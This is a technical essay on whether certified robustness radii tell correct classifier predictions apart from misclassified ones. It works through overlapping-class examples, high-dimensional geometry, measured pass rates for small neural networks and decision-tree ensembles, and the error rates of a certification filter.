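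An image far from the true boundary can still have a small robustness radius. Kindermans and Staats measured distance to the true boundary in the numbers that generate the curve, whereas a certificate concerns the distance in pixels to the learned boundary. The learned boundary was close to almost every image in pixels. An attack with an L2 size of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut the network's accuracy to 12.86%, and it succeeded on easy images as well as difficult ones. A filter that required stability at 0.15 would therefore have rejected most of the correct predictions too. When the researchers added Gaussian noise to the training images, attacks succeeded less often, and mainly on images near the true boundary. Training with noise may therefore make the radius a better guide to how difficult an image is.

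### Overlapping classes

Suppose two classes are equally likely and their inputs follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, one centred on −1 and the other on 1. The best threshold is 0, halfway between the centres, but 15.9% of inputs still fall on the wrong side of it. More training data would not reduce this error, because the classifier is already the best possible.

The errors are most frequent near the boundary because the classes are most evenly mixed there. At a point x, the density of the right-hand class is e^(2x) times that of the left-hand class. An input at distance d from the boundary therefore has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(2d)) of being misclassified. This is 50% at the boundary, 11.9% at a distance of 1, 1.8% at 2 and 0.25% at 3. A filter that requires a larger radius removes the less reliable predictions first:

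| Required radius ε | Inputs accepted | Errors among accepted inputs | Correct inputs that pass | Wrong inputs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 15.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 75.8% | 8.8% | 82.2% | 42.1% |
| 1 | 52.3% | 4.4% | 59.4% | 14.3% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 0.8% | 18.9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.02% |

With the misplaced threshold, a radius of 0.1 removed every error but also removed 5.3% of the correct inputs. Here no finite radius removes every error, because a normal distribution has no endpoint and a few members of each class always lie far on the other side. To get the error rate below 1%, the operator has to reject more than three quarters of the correct predictions.

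Overlap also limits certified accuracy. At ε = 1, exactly half of all inputs are both correctly classified and certified, which is no better than a classifier that always gives the same answer. Zhang and Sun (2024) apply similar reasoning to real data in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, where the Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier. They estimate that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 67.49%, and note that the best methods had reached 62.84% by 2023.

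That estimate is hard to reconcile with the wide gaps that Yang and colleagues found between the CIFAR-10 classes. Their sample shows no overlap at that scale, so any estimate of overlap has to rest on assumptions about images outside the sample. Overlap is more plausible on ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats point to a photograph there that prominently shows both a dog and a pile of cherries, for which either label would be defensible.

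A boundary can also be misplaced when classes overlap, but this may add few errors. In the example, moving the threshold from 0 to 0.1 raises the error rate only from 15.87% to 15.99%, because the inputs between 0 and 0.1 that become misclassified only slightly outnumber those that become correctly classified.

Recent theory bounds how far a trained decision boundary is likely to stray from the best one. Let η(x) be the probability that an input x belongs to class 1. The best classifier returns class 1 wherever η(x) is above one half. A plug-in classifier estimates η from data and applies the same rule to the estimate. The two classifiers can disagree at x only if the estimate is off by at least the gap between η(x) and one half, which is 0.2 where η(x) is 0.7. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses this fact to derive a bound on the chance of disagreement. The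 bound falls exponentially with the square of this gap, once the gap is large enough compared with the estimator's bias.

In the example with two normal distributions, an estimate that is accurate to within 0.05 can change the classifier's decision only where η is between 0.45 and 0.55. All of those points are within about 0.1 of the best boundary. This distance depends on how steeply η rises. If η stayed at 0.52 over a wide region, the same error could change the decision throughout that region. *Dynamics to decision* (2026) reports that, in a two-class example with a known best boundary, a trained network's boundary was 0.0205 input units away from it on average.

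There is also some evidence from outside image classification. *Ductility Design Rules for Tungsten based Refractory High Entropy Alloys* (2026) examines a support vector classifier, a model that separates classes with a flat boundary in a transformed space. The median distance to the boundary was 0.745 for misclassified alloys and 1.233 for correctly classified ones (permutation test, p ≈ 0.0002). Because these distances are measured in the transformed space, they are closer to a logit margin than to a robustness radius.

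### The condition for an error to pass

In both examples, an exact filter accepts a misclassified input if and only if the classifier assigns the same wrong class to every point in the ball of radius ε around it. This follows from the definition of stability, so it holds for any classifier. An incomplete verifier will also reject some of the errors that an exact filter accepts.

A misclassified input can pass even if the classifier correctly labels some of the points in its ball. With the misplaced threshold at 0.1, the misclassified input 0.03 passes at ε = 0.05. Its ball runs from −0.02 to 0.08, and the classifier correctly labels the part below 0. But if the true label is constant within ε of a misclassified input, every point in the ball is an error. For well-separated classes, an error can therefore pass only if the error region contains a whole ball of radius ε.

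For a misclassified input to pass, the classifier must also assign the same wrong class to the whole ball around it. If the pocket between 0.4 and 0.6 were split at 0.5 between two wrong classes, every input in it would be within 0.05 of a boundary, and none would pass at an ε above 0.05. Misclassified inputs are therefore easier to filter when the classifier's mistakes are inconsistent than when it makes the same mistake throughout a region.

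The number of inputs that a filter rejects depends on the size of the boundary. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) starts from a formula Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For small ε, the volume within ε of a smooth boundary is approximately 2ε times the boundary's area. In one dimension, the "area" is the number of boundary points. At ε = 0.05, the filter rejects a stretch of length 0.1 around a single threshold, and adding a pocket with two ends triples this to 0.3.

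Burfitt and colleagues estimated this volume for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew random points and counted how often a quick attack could change the class within ε. Convolutional networks with smaller boundaries were more accurate, but for fully connected networks, which suit images less well, the relationship varied by task. A filter may therefore reject fewer inputs to an accurate convolutional network, but the measurement doesn't distinguish between correctly classified and misclassified inputs.

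### Why high-dimensional regions have little room for balls

A region can contain many inputs and still be too thin to hold a large ball. Each CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A region could span the whole range of possible images in 3,071 directions but be only 0.1 thick in the remaining one. It might contain thousands of images, but no ball inside it could have a radius above 0.05.

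In high dimensions, most points in even a perfectly round region lie close to its surface. If inputs fill a ball of radius r evenly in n dimensions, the share of them at least ε from the surface is (1 − ε/r)ⁿ. With r = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, this share is one half in one dimension, as with the pocket from 0.4 to 0.6, one quarter in two dimensions, and about one in a thousand in ten. In 3,072 dimensions, the radius would have to be about 222 for half of the inputs to be at least 0.05 from the surface, but the largest possible distance between two images with that many dimensions is only about 55. Real images do not fill space evenly, so these numbers are not predictions, but they show that when a region is bounded in every direction, the share of inputs far from its boundary falls quickly as dimensions are added.

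The same geometry reduces the radii of correct inputs. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, relate their radii to how often a classifier fails on noisy images. They start with a correctly classified image and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Assume that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything on the far side of a flat boundary at distance d from the image. Only the part of the noise perpendicular to that boundary matters, and this part has standard deviation σ regardless of the number of pixels. The error rate on noisy copies is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives

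d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the simpler formula for randomized smoothing with pA = 1 − μ.

If σ = 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the distance to the boundary, d, is about 0.23. The typical distance from the image to a noisy copy is σ√n, which is 0.17 for an image with three pixel values, less than d, but 5.54 for an image with 3,072. Random noise of that larger size causes an error only 1% of the time, but a change less than one twentieth as long causes an error if it is in the right direction.

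The half-space example also shows why errors should have small radii. The median noisy copy is about 0.23 from the boundary on the correct side, while the misclassified copies are on average only about 0.034 beyond it, because noise that pushes a copy across the boundary rarely pushes it much further. A filter at ε = 0.1 would accept 91.7% of the correct copies and 4.4% of the wrong ones. These figures are the same in any number of dimensions, but they depend on errors being rare and the boundary being flat. They also describe noisy copies of one image, not a collection of different photographs.

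Ford and colleagues apply the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classical theorem, to noisy copies. It shows that among all error regions containing a share μ of the copies, a half-space gives the largest median distance from a copy to the nearest error, and that distance is −σΦ⁻¹(μ). Splitting the errors into many thin pieces would leave less room for certified-wrong inputs, but it would bring errors closer to more of the correct inputs. An operator would then catch more errors at a given ε but also lose more correct predictions.

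Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, give an extreme example. They trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. The network made no errors on 20 million random points. Yet for random points on the inner sphere, an attack found errors on the same sphere at an average distance of 0.18. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

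"Adversarial Spheres" proves that, for data spread uniformly over a sphere, a fixed error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error. This distance is largest when the errors form a cap, the piece of a sphere that a flat cut slices off. Most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, so on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap containing 1% of the surface comes within about 0.10 of the plane through the equator. Even if only one point in ten million is an error, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.23. Very accurate classifiers can therefore have small certified radii around most of their correct predictions.

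Trained image networks fit the half-space model fairly well. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies became errors, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that an attack could find. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images were close to the predicted line. However, the half-space model can miss nearer errors of another class. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted a misclassification as "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

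Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined the boundary in more directions. For 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the class, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was also close in the directions between them. They conclude that the nearby regions where the network predicts the wrong class are not isolated pockets or sharp spikes. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, moved the boundary further from the images and made it flatter.

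All 100 images were correctly classified, and Ford and colleagues also measured distances from correctly classified images. Their results explain why correct predictions can have small radii, but don't show whether wrong predictions have smaller ones. To compare them, researchers have to measure both groups in the same network. Yan and Weng (2025) did this in *RAT* and found that errors were closer to the boundary. They also found that adversarial training increased the radii of both groups without separating them any better.

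### What can break the pattern

The misplaced-boundary explanation assumes that the classifier has learned approximately the right rule. If it has learned a wrong rule for a whole group of inputs, such as always calling a lynx a cat, the errors can lie far from any boundary. Too little training may also leave large gaps in what the network has learned. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) suspect such "holes" in a CIFAR-10 network with 73.66% accuracy. Even for linear classifiers with several classes and normally distributed inputs, it is not immediately obvious that a significant fraction of the misclassified examples from two classes lie near the decision boundary, as *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) notes.

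The half-space calculation assumes that the boundary is roughly flat at the scale of the noise. Ford and colleagues found an exception in an adversarially trained MNIST network. It had become more robust to small perturbations but no better on noisy images, so its error rate in noise predicted its radii poorly.

When classes overlap, the tendency of misclassified inputs to lie near the boundary depends on the classes becoming less mixed further away. This happens with normal distributions but not with some others, such as Cauchy distributions, which are also bell-shaped but produce extreme values much more often. For two Cauchy distributions, again centred on −1 and 1, the best threshold is still 0, and the error rate is 25%. The chance of error falls to 14.6% at a distance of about 1.4 from the boundary, then rises to 40% at a distance of 10, because extreme values are almost as likely to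 come from either class. If the operator required stability at ε = 10, 6.4% of the inputs would remain, and 45% of those would be misclassified.

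## Measured radii of correct and misclassified inputs

To test whether a trained classifier's errors are certified less often than its correct predictions, researchers must compute certificates for both, using a method that ignores the true labels. Many evaluations leave out the errors because they certify only correctly classified inputs or report only certified accuracy. Researchers have measured both groups for small neural networks and decision tree ensembles, and the difference ranges from very large to almost none.

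The pass rate of a group is the share of its inputs that are certified at ε. Let a be the pass rate of correctly classified inputs and b the pass rate of misclassified ones. A certification filter is useful only if a is well above b.

### Small neural networks

Liu and colleagues made the first systematic comparison in 2020. They said nobody had previously used the robustness radius to decide whether to trust a prediction at runtime. They used the ERAN verifier, which checks whether a prediction is stable within a given L-infinity distance but doesn't compute a radius, so they searched for the radius by bisection between 0 and 0.256, stopping once the range was narrower than 0.001.

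ERAN's complete mode gives the robustness radius to within that tolerance, and its faster incomplete mode gives a certified radius. Neither mode uses the true label. The researchers used labels only to sort the test images into groups, including the first 100 that a network classified correctly and the first 100 that it misclassified.

The table gives the mean certified radii for three of their networks.

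| Network | Accuracy | Mean radius, correct | Mean radius, wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three hidden layers of 30 neurons | 95.82% | 0.0227 | 0.0056 | 4.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.62% | 0.0175 | 0.0064 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 73.66% | 0.0017 | 0.0009 | 1.9 |

Each of these means was calculated from only 10 images. Liu and colleagues thought 10 were enough to compare averages, and some of the attacks they ran on the same networks were slow. In all 34 networks they trained, the correct group had the larger mean, usually by a factor of two to four. This is weaker evidence than 34 separate experiments would be, because the first ten correctly classified test images are largely the same for every accurate MNIST network.

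The ratio of 4.1 is also a favourable case. The researchers trained two more networks of the same design, with ratios of 2.7 and 2.8. For a larger network, with five hidden layers of 200 neurons, the mean for correct images fell to 0.0101 while the mean for wrong ones stayed at 0.0054, a ratio of 1.9. Larger networks may really have smaller radii around their correct predictions, or the incomplete verifier may lose more precision on larger networks, and the means don't show which.

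The CIFAR-10 result is the least certain. The two means differ by 0.0008, less than the only search tolerance the paper states, although Liu and colleagues report that the correct group also had significantly larger radii when they measured 100 images per group. Both means are smaller than 1/255, or about 0.0039, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record, so the average certificate for this network covers no other image that a camera could store. A radius this small may still help rank predictions by reliability, but it offers no practical protection against tampering.

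### Rejection rates at different thresholds

The radii of correct and misclassified inputs can have different means and still overlap heavily, so an operator needs to know how many inputs in each group fall below a given radius. Liu and colleagues counted them for the convolutional MNIST network, using the first 100 images in each group and then 100 chosen at random.

| Required radius | Correct rejected, first 100 | Correct rejected, random 100 | Wrong rejected, first 100 | Wrong rejected, random 100 |
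|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 29% |
| 0.006 | 0% | 0% | 49% | 48% |
| 0.008 | 2% | 1% | 66% | 69% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 4% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.012 | 8% | 7% | 89% | 90% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 16% | 97% | 95% |
| 0.016 | 24% | 28% | 100% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.006, the filter rejects about half of the misclassified images and none of the correct ones in either sample. At 0.010, it rejects 3% of the first 100 correct images and 75% of the first 100 misclassified ones, so a is 97% and b is 25%. At 0.016, it rejects every misclassified image in both samples, along with about a quarter of the correct ones.

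At 98.62% accuracy, the network made only about 138 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, so the two samples of 100 errors must share at least 62 images. The agreement between these samples is therefore weak evidence, although the random sample is still a real check on the results for correct images. With so few errors, a pass rate measured at 25% could easily be 17% or 34% in a larger collection. Finding no certified errors among 100 is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%.

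The thresholds are very small. A radius of 0.010 is about two and a half brightness levels out of 255, and no image in any group had a certified radius above 0.04. Researchers usually test defences on MNIST at ε = 0.1. A filter set to that value would have rejected all of this network's predictions, including the correct ones. The gap between correct and wrong inputs appears only within a narrow range of ε that depends on the network. For the CIFAR-10 network, even 0.010 is far above the average radius of the correct images.

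### Errors made on purpose

Liu and colleagues also measured the certified radii of adversarial examples, which varied with the kind of attack. The Carlini–Wagner and HopSkipJump attacks search for the smallest change that causes an error, so they leave images just beyond the decision boundary. On the convolutional MNIST network, these images had mean certified radii of 0.0021 and 0.0011, respectively, compared with 0.0064 for ordinary errors. At a threshold of 0.010, the filter rejected all the images from both attacks.

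The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) instead takes a single step of fixed size, which can carry the image well past the boundary. The filter at 0.010 still rejected at least 95% of these images on MNIST. But on the CIFAR-10 network, FGSM images made with a step of 0.1 had the same mean radius as correctly classified images, 0.0017. In another CIFAR-10 network with a different activation function, images made with the same step had a mean radius of 0.0029, higher than the 0.0025 for correctly classified images.

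A high rejection rate for adversarial examples is poor evidence that a stability test will catch ordinary errors. An attacker who minimises the change to an image leaves it close to the decision boundary, where the test works best. Ordinary misclassified images need not be so close, and in the MNIST network their radii were three to six times as large as those of adversarial examples.

### Exact radii and certified radii

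An incomplete verifier might create a false gap between correct and misclassified inputs. If its bounds were looser around misclassified inputs, those inputs would get smaller certified radii even if their robustness radii were just as large. Liu and colleagues could check this on their smallest network, which has three layers of 30 neurons, by running ERAN in its complete mode on the same images.

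The correct images also had much larger exact radii. The nonzero certified radii were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones, so an image with a certified radius of 0.010 might have had an exact radius between 0.010 and about 0.023. The difference between the groups was still visible despite this wide range for individual images.

The check was slow, even though the network has only 100 neurons. Each call in complete mode took 11 seconds on average, and the binary search needs eight or nine calls, so one radius took about a minute and a half. A call in incomplete mode took about 0.24 seconds. For the convolutional network, the researchers could not get exact radii after several days of computing, so its rejection rates come from certified radii alone.

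An operator can use certified radii as long as they separate correct inputs from misclassified ones. Once she has chosen a threshold, she doesn't need the binary search, because one verifier call shows whether a prediction passes. That call took 0.23 seconds for the convolutional MNIST network and 1.7 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network on a desktop computer without a graphics processor.

How clearly the radii separate correctly classified and misclassified images depends on the tool. Liu and colleagues found a less clear separation with CLEVER, which estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example without proving a bound, than with ERAN.

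### Whether the radii follow a normal distribution

Liu and colleagues also claim that the radii of correctly classified inputs often follow a normal distribution. They hoped to use this against attackers, who would then have to produce images whose radii were large enough and also followed that distribution.

For each of the 34 networks, they applied the D'Agostino–Pearson test to the certified radii of the first 100 correctly classified images, and treated the radii as normally distributed if the p-value was above 0.05. They report that 25 networks pass and nine fail. However, 12 of the p-values are below 0.05 and nine are below 0.01, so their count seems to use a lower cutoff than the one they state. The small network for which they computed exact radii fails the test with both its exact and its certified radii.

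Passing the test doesn't show that the radii are normally distributed. With 100 images, the test can easily miss a moderate departure from normality, and a radius can never be negative, so the fit can only be approximate. The operator mainly cares about the lower end of the distribution, since that determines how many correct predictions she loses. She can count those on a labelled sample without assuming a shape for the distribution.

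A second filter based on the claim accepts an image if its certified radius is at least 0.014, or if adding it to a window of 50 recently accepted images doesn't make their radii look much less normally distributed. The test used 100 correctly classified images, 400 adversarial examples and one misclassified image. The threshold alone accepted 87 of the correct images and none of the other images. The normality condition recovered 10 of the remaining 13 correct images when the images arrived group by group, but the filter did worse when they arrived in random order. Because the test included only one misclassified image, it provides almost no evidence about ordinary errors.

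### Random forests, verified on whole test sets

Decision trees allow a more thorough test, because complete verification is much faster for them. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of comparisons, each between one input number and a threshold. The inputs that give the same results in these comparisons form a box with sides parallel to the axes. The ball of radius ε under the L-infinity distance is also such a box, so a program can work out exactly which predictions are possible within the ball. A random forest combines the votes of many trees and is harder to verify, because the program has to consider combinations of results from different trees.

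Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Abstract Interpretation of Decision Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, present Silva, a complete verifier for decision tree ensembles. They ran it on all 10,000 MNIST test images, allowing every pixel to change by one brightness level out of 255. They divided the images into four groups: correct and stable ("robustness"), correct and unstable ("fragility"), wrong and stable ("vulnerability"), and wrong and unstable ("breakage"). The third group is the certified-wrong inputs.

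These figures are shares of all images, so each must be divided by the size of its group to give a pass rate. In a forest of 25 trees with a maximum depth of 25 questions, 96.2% of images were classified correctly and 39.3% were both correct and stable, so the pass rate for correct images, a, is 39.3/96.2, or about 41%. The other 3.8% were misclassified, and 0.1% of all images were both misclassified and stable, so the pass rate for misclassified images, b, is about 3%. Because the 0.1% is rounded, b could be anywhere from 1% to 4%.

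| Trees | Maximum depth | Accuracy | Correct inputs certified (a) | Wrong inputs certified (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 76.1% | 24% | 9% |
| 5 | 25 | 91.3% | 31% | 5–6% |
| 25 | 5 | 85.6% | 22% | 3–4% |
| 25 | 25 | 96.2% | 41% | 1–4% |
| 50 | 25 | 96.5% | 43–46% | 1–4% |

The last row gives a range for a because a few checks reached the time limit of one second per image. A correct prediction was at least ten times as likely as a wrong one to get a certificate in the two most accurate forests, but only about two and a half times as likely in the smallest and least accurate forest. Higher accuracy and larger size were both associated with a wider gap, but five forests on one dataset aren't enough to separate their effects.

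These results are stronger than those for neural networks in two respects. They cover every error in the test set instead of a sample, and the verifier is complete, so an image fails only if a change of class or a tie is possible within ε. Silva was also fast, checking all 10,000 images for the forest of 25 trees with depth 25 in 29 seconds.

However, this filter rejects most of the correct predictions, even at the smallest change that an image file can record. Ordinary forests can be very unstable. In one example, a forest of 100 trees correctly classified a handwritten 7, but changes of a single brightness level left its votes tied between 2 and 7. The convolutional network at 0.010 kept 97% of its correct predictions but accepted 25% of its errors, while the forest kept 41% and accepted about 3%. Which is preferable depends on how harmful a rejection is.

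### Boosted trees with almost no gap

In the same study, Ranzato and Zanella got a less favourable result when they verified models on the Sensorless dataset. Each input in this dataset consists of 48 numbers derived from electric current signals and belongs to one of 11 classes. They let each number change by up to 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. Besides random forests, they tested gradient boosted trees, where each new tree is trained to correct the mistakes of the earlier ones.

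They do not list the certified-wrong inputs for this dataset, because these never exceeded 0.8% of the test set. The missing figures follow from the others by subtraction. If S is the share of all inputs that are stable, R the share that are both correct and stable, and A the accuracy, then

a = R / A and b = (S − R) / (1 − A).

For example, a boosted model with 30 trees of depth 5 had S = 13.8%, R = 13.6% and A = 98.4%, so about 0.2% of inputs (S − R) were wrong and stable. Only 1.6% of inputs were wrong, so about one error in eight had a certificate, compared with about one in seven correct inputs. Rounding makes b uncertain, so the table gives the range that the published figures allow.

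| Model on Sensorless | Accuracy | Correct inputs certified (a) | Wrong inputs certified (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 20 trees, depth 5 | 89.8% | 31% | 1–3% |
| Random forest, 35 trees, depth 5 | 89.8% | 38% | 7–9% |
| Boosted, 15 trees, depth 5 | 97.0% | 19% | 13–17% |
| Boosted, 20 trees, depth 5 | 97.7% | 16% | 9–17% |
| Boosted, 20 trees, depth 6 | 98.5% | 29% | 13–27% |
| Boosted, 30 trees, depth 5 | 98.4% | 14% | 6–19% |

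The gap between the shares of correct and incorrect predictions with certificates is again wide for the random forests. It is small for the boosted models, and in some of them the two shares may be equal. Rejecting uncertified predictions from the boosted model with 30 trees would discard about 86% of its correct predictions, and the predictions that remained would be hardly more reliable than before. The boosted model with 25 trees of depth 7 did better. At most about a tenth of its errors had certificates, compared with 15% of its correct predictions.

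High accuracy therefore does not guarantee a wide gap, since the boosted models in the table are more accurate than the random forests. A demanding test does not guarantee one either. With two overlapping normal distributions, about 1% of the errors meet a radius that only 19% of the correct inputs meet. The boosted model with 15 trees certified the same share of its correct inputs but 13–17% of its errors. Those certified errors must lie in regions where the model is consistently wrong, and there are too many for a slightly misplaced boundary to be a likely cause. Ranzato and Zanella don't examine these errors, so we don't know what they have in common.

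### Models trained to be stable

Ordinary models often have radii too small for a filter to be practical, so an operator might prefer a model trained to have larger radii. Ranzato and Zanella (2020), in *Genetic Adversarial Training of Decision Trees*, train such models with Meta-Silvae. It keeps a population of decision trees, combines and alters them at random, and favours those with the best scores, weighted 90% on accuracy and 10% on stability. Silva computes the stability.

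Their results include both S and R for six datasets. The model made no errors on one of them, and subtraction again gives the pass rates for the other five.

| Dataset | ε, as a share of the input range | Test inputs | Correct inputs certified (a) | Wrong inputs certified (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 against 5 | 30.2% | 2,026 | 95% | 40–45% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 30.2% | 1,989 | 90% | 29–35% |
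| Cod-rna | 2.5% | 271,617 | 92% | 34–39% |
| Diabetes | 5% | 154 | 78% | 41% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10% | 10,000 | 52% | 15% |

In all five models, correct predictions have certificates more often than wrong ones, but only by a factor of about two to three and a half. Some of these rates are based on very few errors. In the diabetes data, 15 of 37 misclassified inputs had certificates, and the model for 1 against 5 made only 42 or 43 errors. The rate for cod-rna, a two-class dataset with eight numbers per input, is much more reliable because that model made about 12,000 errors, of which roughly 4,300 had certificates.

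The training objective helps explain the high rates. Its stability score counts every stable prediction, right or wrong, so making an error stable raises the score as much as making a correct prediction stable. Ranzato and Zanella note that training for stability alone would always produce a model that gives the same answer for every input. The 90% weight on accuracy prevents this, but it does not make the remaining errors unstable.

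The number of classes may also matter. Four of the five datasets have only two classes, so neighbouring errors of the same true class always get the same wrong answer. With ten classes, neighbouring errors can get different wrong answers, which makes them less stable. Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, has the lowest b. But its model is a forest of 50 trees, while the others are single trees, so this is only weak evidence that the number of classes matters.

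Ordinary random forests were less stable at these values of ε, by an amount that varied with the dataset. On cod-rna, the ordinary forest was stable on 62% of the test inputs, compared with 90% for the Meta-Silvae tree. On 2 against 6, the ordinary forest was 99.2% accurate but not stable on a single test image. Training for stability made a filter possible on that dataset, but the filter accepted about a third of the errors. Ranzato and Zanella do not give R for the ordinary forests on these datasets, so we can't tell from their results how much of b comes from the training and how much from the data.

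### A satellite classifier tested only on correct inputs

In a more recent study from industry, *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025) verify part of a system that checks a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning disks that turn the satellite, for faults. The system measures a wheel's spin rate and friction, summarises changes in the friction as histograms, and passes these to two neural networks. Each network has a single hidden layer of 10 neurons and classifies one type of anomaly as absent or as present at one of three levels of urgency.

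The researchers used Marabou, a verifier that is complete for networks of this kind. They altered the original measurements instead of the histograms, for example by adding noise, removing data points or scaling the signal. No tool could follow these changes exactly through the data processing, so they made 10 altered copies of each series of measurements, computed the histograms, and used Marabou to check every histogram between the lowest and highest values observed. Marabou's proof holds for this whole range, but it may not cover every possible alteration, because 10 copies can miss some possible histograms. The range can also include histograms that no alteration would produce.

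Scaling the signal by more than 2% changed many correct classifications, while removing data points had little effect on most classes. The classifications were more stable when the researchers checked only whether the networks still detected an anomaly, not its urgency. In one case, with noise of 0.5% of the signal's amplitude, Marabou found a histogram that raised the urgency from level 1 to level 2.

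Longuet and colleagues call this property "local robustness" and note that a draft standard for machine learning in aviation calls it "stability". Their definition doesn't involve the true label, so they could have tested errors too, but they tested only correctly classified series and report the share that passed. This gives a value for a but not for b. The system made enough mistakes for a comparison. For one type of anomaly, it assigned the wrong urgency to about 20% of the level 2 cases and 14% of the level 3 cases. If ground staff knew how many of those mistakes were stable, they could judge whether a stable urgency level deserves more trust.

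### Differences between training runs

Most of these pass rates come from a single trained model, and another training run on the same data might give different ones. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) finds that certified robustness varies widely between neural networks that differ only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. Ranzato and Zanella repeated their genetic training 1,000 times per dataset with different seeds. On most datasets, stability stayed within five percentage points of the median. But on the ionosphere dataset, half of the trees were stable on at least 65% of the inputs, while others were stable on fewer than 30%.

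Neither result shows how the gap between a and b varies. The two rates might rise and fall together, which would leave the gap intact. But Liu and colleagues trained three small MNIST networks to the same design, and the ratio between the mean radii ranged from 2.7 to 4.1, which suggests that the gap can change. An operator should therefore measure both rates on the model she will use, and again after retraining.

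### Larger networks and randomized smoothing

All the models in these comparisons are small by current standards. Liu and colleagues excluded the more accurate CIFAR-10 networks of their day because verifiers could not handle them. Researchers now run verifiers on networks with millions of parameters, so they could repeat the experiment on much better classifiers. All the comparisons use the L-infinity distance, so their results may not carry over to the L2 certificates of Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing.

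For randomized smoothing, *RRISE* (2026) reports classification accuracy on four datasets for inputs whose most common class receives between 50% and 75% of the votes from noisy copies. By the simpler smoothing formula, a 75% vote share corresponds to a radius of about 0.67σ, so these inputs have the smallest certified radii.

Converting accuracy at a given radius into a pass rate also requires the size of the group and the overall error rate. Suppose, for illustration, that this group contains 10% of all inputs, that the classifier gets 40% of them wrong, and that its overall error rate is 8%. The group's errors then make up 4% of all inputs, which is half of all errors, and its correct predictions make up 6% of all inputs, out of the 92% classified correctly overall. If every input outside the group has a larger radius, a filter at 0.67σ would reject 50% of the errors and 6.5% of the correct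 predictions.

Evaluations could also report the two pass rates directly. Zhou and colleagues partly do this for patch defences by reporting both certified accuracy and a "certified ratio" that counts all certified inputs, right or wrong. Where the certificate doesn't depend on the true label, these two figures are S and R, which together with ordinary accuracy are enough to calculate a and b.

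## The unequal error rates of a certification filter

An operator can treat a certification filter as a diagnostic test, in which misclassification is the disease and a missing certificate is the positive result. The test's performance depends partly on how common the disease is, so the operator needs the classifier's overall error rate, e, as well as the pass rates a and b.

### From pass rates to error rates

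Correct predictions make up a share 1 − e of all inputs, and a fraction a of them pass the filter. Wrong predictions make up the share e, and a fraction b of them pass. Adding the two groups that pass gives the coverage, which is the share of all inputs that the filter accepts:

coverage = eb + (1 − e)a.

The selective risk is the error rate among accepted inputs:

selective risk = eb / (eb + (1 − e)a).

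The rejected inputs consist of a share e(1 − b) that were wrong and a share (1 − e)(1 − a) that were correct, so

share of rejections that were errors = e(1 − b) / (e(1 − b) + (1 − e)(1 − a)).

If a equals b, the selective risk is e. The filter then discards predictions without making the rest more reliable, which is roughly what happened with some of the boosted trees on the Sensorless data.

The convolutional MNIST network that Liu and colleagues tested has an error rate of 1.38%. At ε = 0.010, a was 97% and b was 25%. On 10,000 images, these rates would give the following results:

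| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 9,566 | 296 | 9,862 |
| Wrong predictions | 34.5 | 103.5 | 138 |
| All predictions | 9,600.5 | 399.5 | 10,000 |

About 35 of the 9,601 accepted predictions are wrong, so the filter lowers the error rate from 1.38% to 0.36%. It catches three quarters of the errors but also rejects 3% of the correct predictions. Only 26% of the rejected predictions are errors, so a human reviewer who checked them all would find almost three correct predictions for every error.

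### Why most rejected predictions are correct

Before the test, the odds that a prediction is wrong are 138 to 9,862, or about 1 to 71. Failing the test multiplies these odds by (1 − b)/(1 − a) = 0.75/0.03 = 25. The new odds are 25 to 71, which is a 26% probability of error. A missing certificate is thus strong evidence of an error, but errors are so rare overall that the prediction is still more likely to be correct.

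Passing multiplies the odds of misclassification by b/a, or about 0.26, taking them from 1 to 71 down to 1 to 277. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. Accepted predictions are very reliable here mainly because the network was already right 98.62% of the time.

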